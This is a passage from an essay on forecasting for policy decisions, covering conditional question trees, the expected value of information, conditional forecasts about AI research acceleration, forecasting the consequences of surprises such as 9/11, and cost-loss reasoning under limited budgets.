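Scoblic and Tetlock point to forecasters' success in the intelligence tournaments, but offer no test in which planners who used question clusters made better decisions than planners who didn't. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute have used a similar mix of scenarios and probabilities to look for promising AI risk policies, according to *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*. This shows that people can carry out the method, but not that it produced better policies.

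### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Question clusters still depend on planners' hunches about which events matter. A conditional tree makes those hunches explicit. It starts with a distant outcome and branches on whether earlier events happen, with a separate probability for the outcome on each branch. People can then keep the questions whose answers would change their forecast most.

One simple measure of this is the expected squared change in the forecast. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. A possible warning event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her forecast to 30%. If it doesn't happen, her forecast falls to 5%. The expected squared change is

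0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.01

Learning the final outcome would give 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the warning question provides about 11% of the most she could learn. An event that would raise her forecast to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening would provide less than 1%.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts.

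McCaslin and colleagues compared some of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question from the interviews was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and people failing to respond effectively. It provided 6.3% of the maximum information, on average, while the most informative website question provided 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in forty.

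The result depends on eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. It also measures how much they expect to change their minds, and they may not actually do so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether they do as the 2030 questions resolve. The process was also labor-intensive, requiring more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

People with different views also need different question trees. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares people who are worried about AI with sceptics, and finds that largely different questions would change the two groups' minds. Worried participants tended to choose questions about progress in aligning AI, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI.

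A question can also be very informative without being useful for a decision. In the example, the warning event would raise the person's forecast only to 30%, so she wouldn't take a precaution with a C/L of 40% whether or not the event occurred. If the C/L were 20%, the same question could change her decision.

Karger and colleagues suggest testing trees on policymakers in a randomised trial. One group would see forecasts on questions from well-constructed trees, and the other would see forecasts on questions picked from public websites. The researchers predict that the first group would update faster. That would be a useful result, but the trial would also need to check whether the policymakers made better choices. Karger and colleagues also estimate that better questions, forecasts, explanations and policy comparisons could together cut a 10% extinction risk to 5.7%, compared with 8% for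 ordinary expert advice, though they call those effect sizes guesswork.

### Forecasts that depend on an advance

Conditional forecasts can also prepare people for a breakthrough before anyone knows whether it will happen. In a 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated what would follow if AI became very good at AI research. The main question was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

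| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved. The figures also say something about how likely they thought the condition was. A person's 8% has to be an average of her forecasts with and without the advance, so if she gives 18% with it, she can give the advance at most a 44% chance. An expert who moves only from 20% to 20.5% must either be nearly sure the advance will come or think it matters little. (These are only rough readings, because a group's medians needn't fit together as one person's forecasts should.)

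A government could use such forecasts to decide in advance when to act. If a precaution had a C/L of 10%, a government relying on the superforecasters' figures would wait and take it as soon as AI passed the test, while one relying on the experts' figures would take it straight away.

The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates, but they did not converge. Someone with a C/L of 5% would therefore still have to choose which group to believe.

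METR calls the results only suggestive because just 18 people took part and some interpreted the questions differently. The forecasts also don't show what would cause an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that, on three of four measures, the best-fitting trend is two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for other models. These measures track capability, not effective compute, and the change coincided with new training methods and more computing power used to run the models. Progress can therefore speed up before AI can replace researchers, and a government that waited for the month-long projects might act too late.

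### Forecasting what follows a surprise

After a surprise, people often know much better which questions to ask. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner accept that nobody has shown that superforecasters could foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001. But they argue that superforecasters could have answered many of the questions that came next, such as whether the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, would hand over Osama bin Laden. Since much of a black swan's impact comes from its consequences, they think anyone who could forecast those consequences would have partly forecast the black swan.

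The timing of these questions would have suited the intelligence tournaments, which mostly asked about events between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. President Bush demanded bin Laden's handover on 20 September 2001, American bombing began on 7 October, and the Taliban lost Kabul in mid-November. However, nobody ran such a tournament that year, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well forecasters would have done.

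Some decisions that autumn needed a probability. Insurers, for example, had to decide whether to keep covering buildings against terrorism. For a $1 billion building, a yearly premium of $10 million covers the expected loss only if the chance of the building being destroyed is at most 1% a year. Many insurers stopped offering cover. A forecaster with a good record might have helped them set a price, although there were few similar attacks to learn from.

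More surprises can follow the first. Within about a week of the September 11 attacks, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, after a longer series of decisions. If a consequence depends on four steps, each with a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, it has only a 24% chance of happening that way. The total chance may be higher, because the forecaster may have missed other routes to the same result.

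In autumn 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock reported a 68% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine would be widely available by 31 March 2021. By that date, Americans had received more than 100 million doses. One correct forecast proves little, but a company deciding how long to rent extra space could have used that number, even if it had not foreseen the pandemic.

Forecasting the consequences of breakthroughs may be particularly useful, because breakthroughs often take years to have their full effect. The first atomic bomb came more than six years after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. Forecasters who had never thought of fission could have started asking in January 1939 whether it released neutrons, and whether anyone could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. Useful questions about the laser would have been much harder to list, because its most valuable applications depended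 on ideas that nobody had yet had.

### Small refinements and limited budgets

Taleb and his co-authors doubt that raising a probability from 15% to 17% makes any practical difference. By the cost-and-loss rule, it matters only to people whose C/L lies between those figures. Suppose many people each face a loss of $1 billion and their ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If 17% is correct, the improvement changes the decisions of 2% of them and is worth $200,000 per person on average:

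average gain = L × (change in probability)² / 2

Correcting an estimate from 1% to 10% is worth about $4 million per person, or 20 times as much. So Taleb is mostly right about small refinements, but the example doesn't represent the larger corrections that forecasters might make.

The same calculation helps explain why the Brier score gives so little weight to rare events. Palmer and Richardson report Murphy's finding that a standard skill score based on the Brier score equals the average economic value of forecasts to people whose ratios are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Only 1% of those people have a ratio below 1%, but someone deciding whether to guard against a catastrophe may well have a ratio that low, because the loss is so large.

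If the ratios are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, a quarter of people fall in each tenfold range. Correcting a forecast from 0.1% to 1% is then worth about $1.5 million per person, compared with about $40,000 if the ratios are spread evenly on a linear scale. Tenfold corrections to small probabilities could be very valuable, but nobody has shown that forecasters can make them reliably.

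Taleb would rather spend money on robustness, or protection that works whatever happens, but budgets limit how much protection anyone can buy. Karger and colleagues give an example with three policies: one costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1%, another costs $100 million and cuts it by 2%, and the third costs $1 billion and cuts it by 5%. The cheapest cuts the risk most per dollar, but a government with $100 million to spend on a single policy should choose the one that cuts it by 2%.

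Spending on a forecast threat can also leave less money for robustness. Suppose a health agency can spend $50 million on either a vaccine against one known virus, which would prevent 60% of the damage from that virus, or better hospital ventilation, which would prevent 20% of the damage from any outbreak. An epidemic of the known virus would cost $10 billion, and the expected loss from all other outbreaks, including those nobody has thought of, is $300 million.

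| Chance of an epidemic of the known virus | Expected loss the vaccine prevents | Expected loss ventilation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 million | $160 million |
| 1.5% | $90 million | $90 million |
| 1% | $60 million | $80 million |

To choose between the two, the agency only needs to know whether the chance of an epidemic is above or below 1.5%. If good forecasters all say about 5%, the vaccine is probably the better choice even if their estimates are too high by a factor of two. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, betting on one virus is much harder to justify. Ventilation would then be safer, because if the known virus never causes an epidemic, ventilation still prevents at least $60 million of expected losses, while the vaccine prevents none.

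A better forecast also has to reach the people who control the money. In 1973 Henry Kissinger said it would help to have "estimates of the relevant betting odds" when making policy. Nearly fifty years later, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) found in *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* that American government forecasting was still underdeveloped. fp21 warns that forecasts may have little effect on policymakers who took no part in producing them. The health agency could avoid that problem by working out its 1.5% threshold before asking forecasters whether the epidemic's probability is above or below it.
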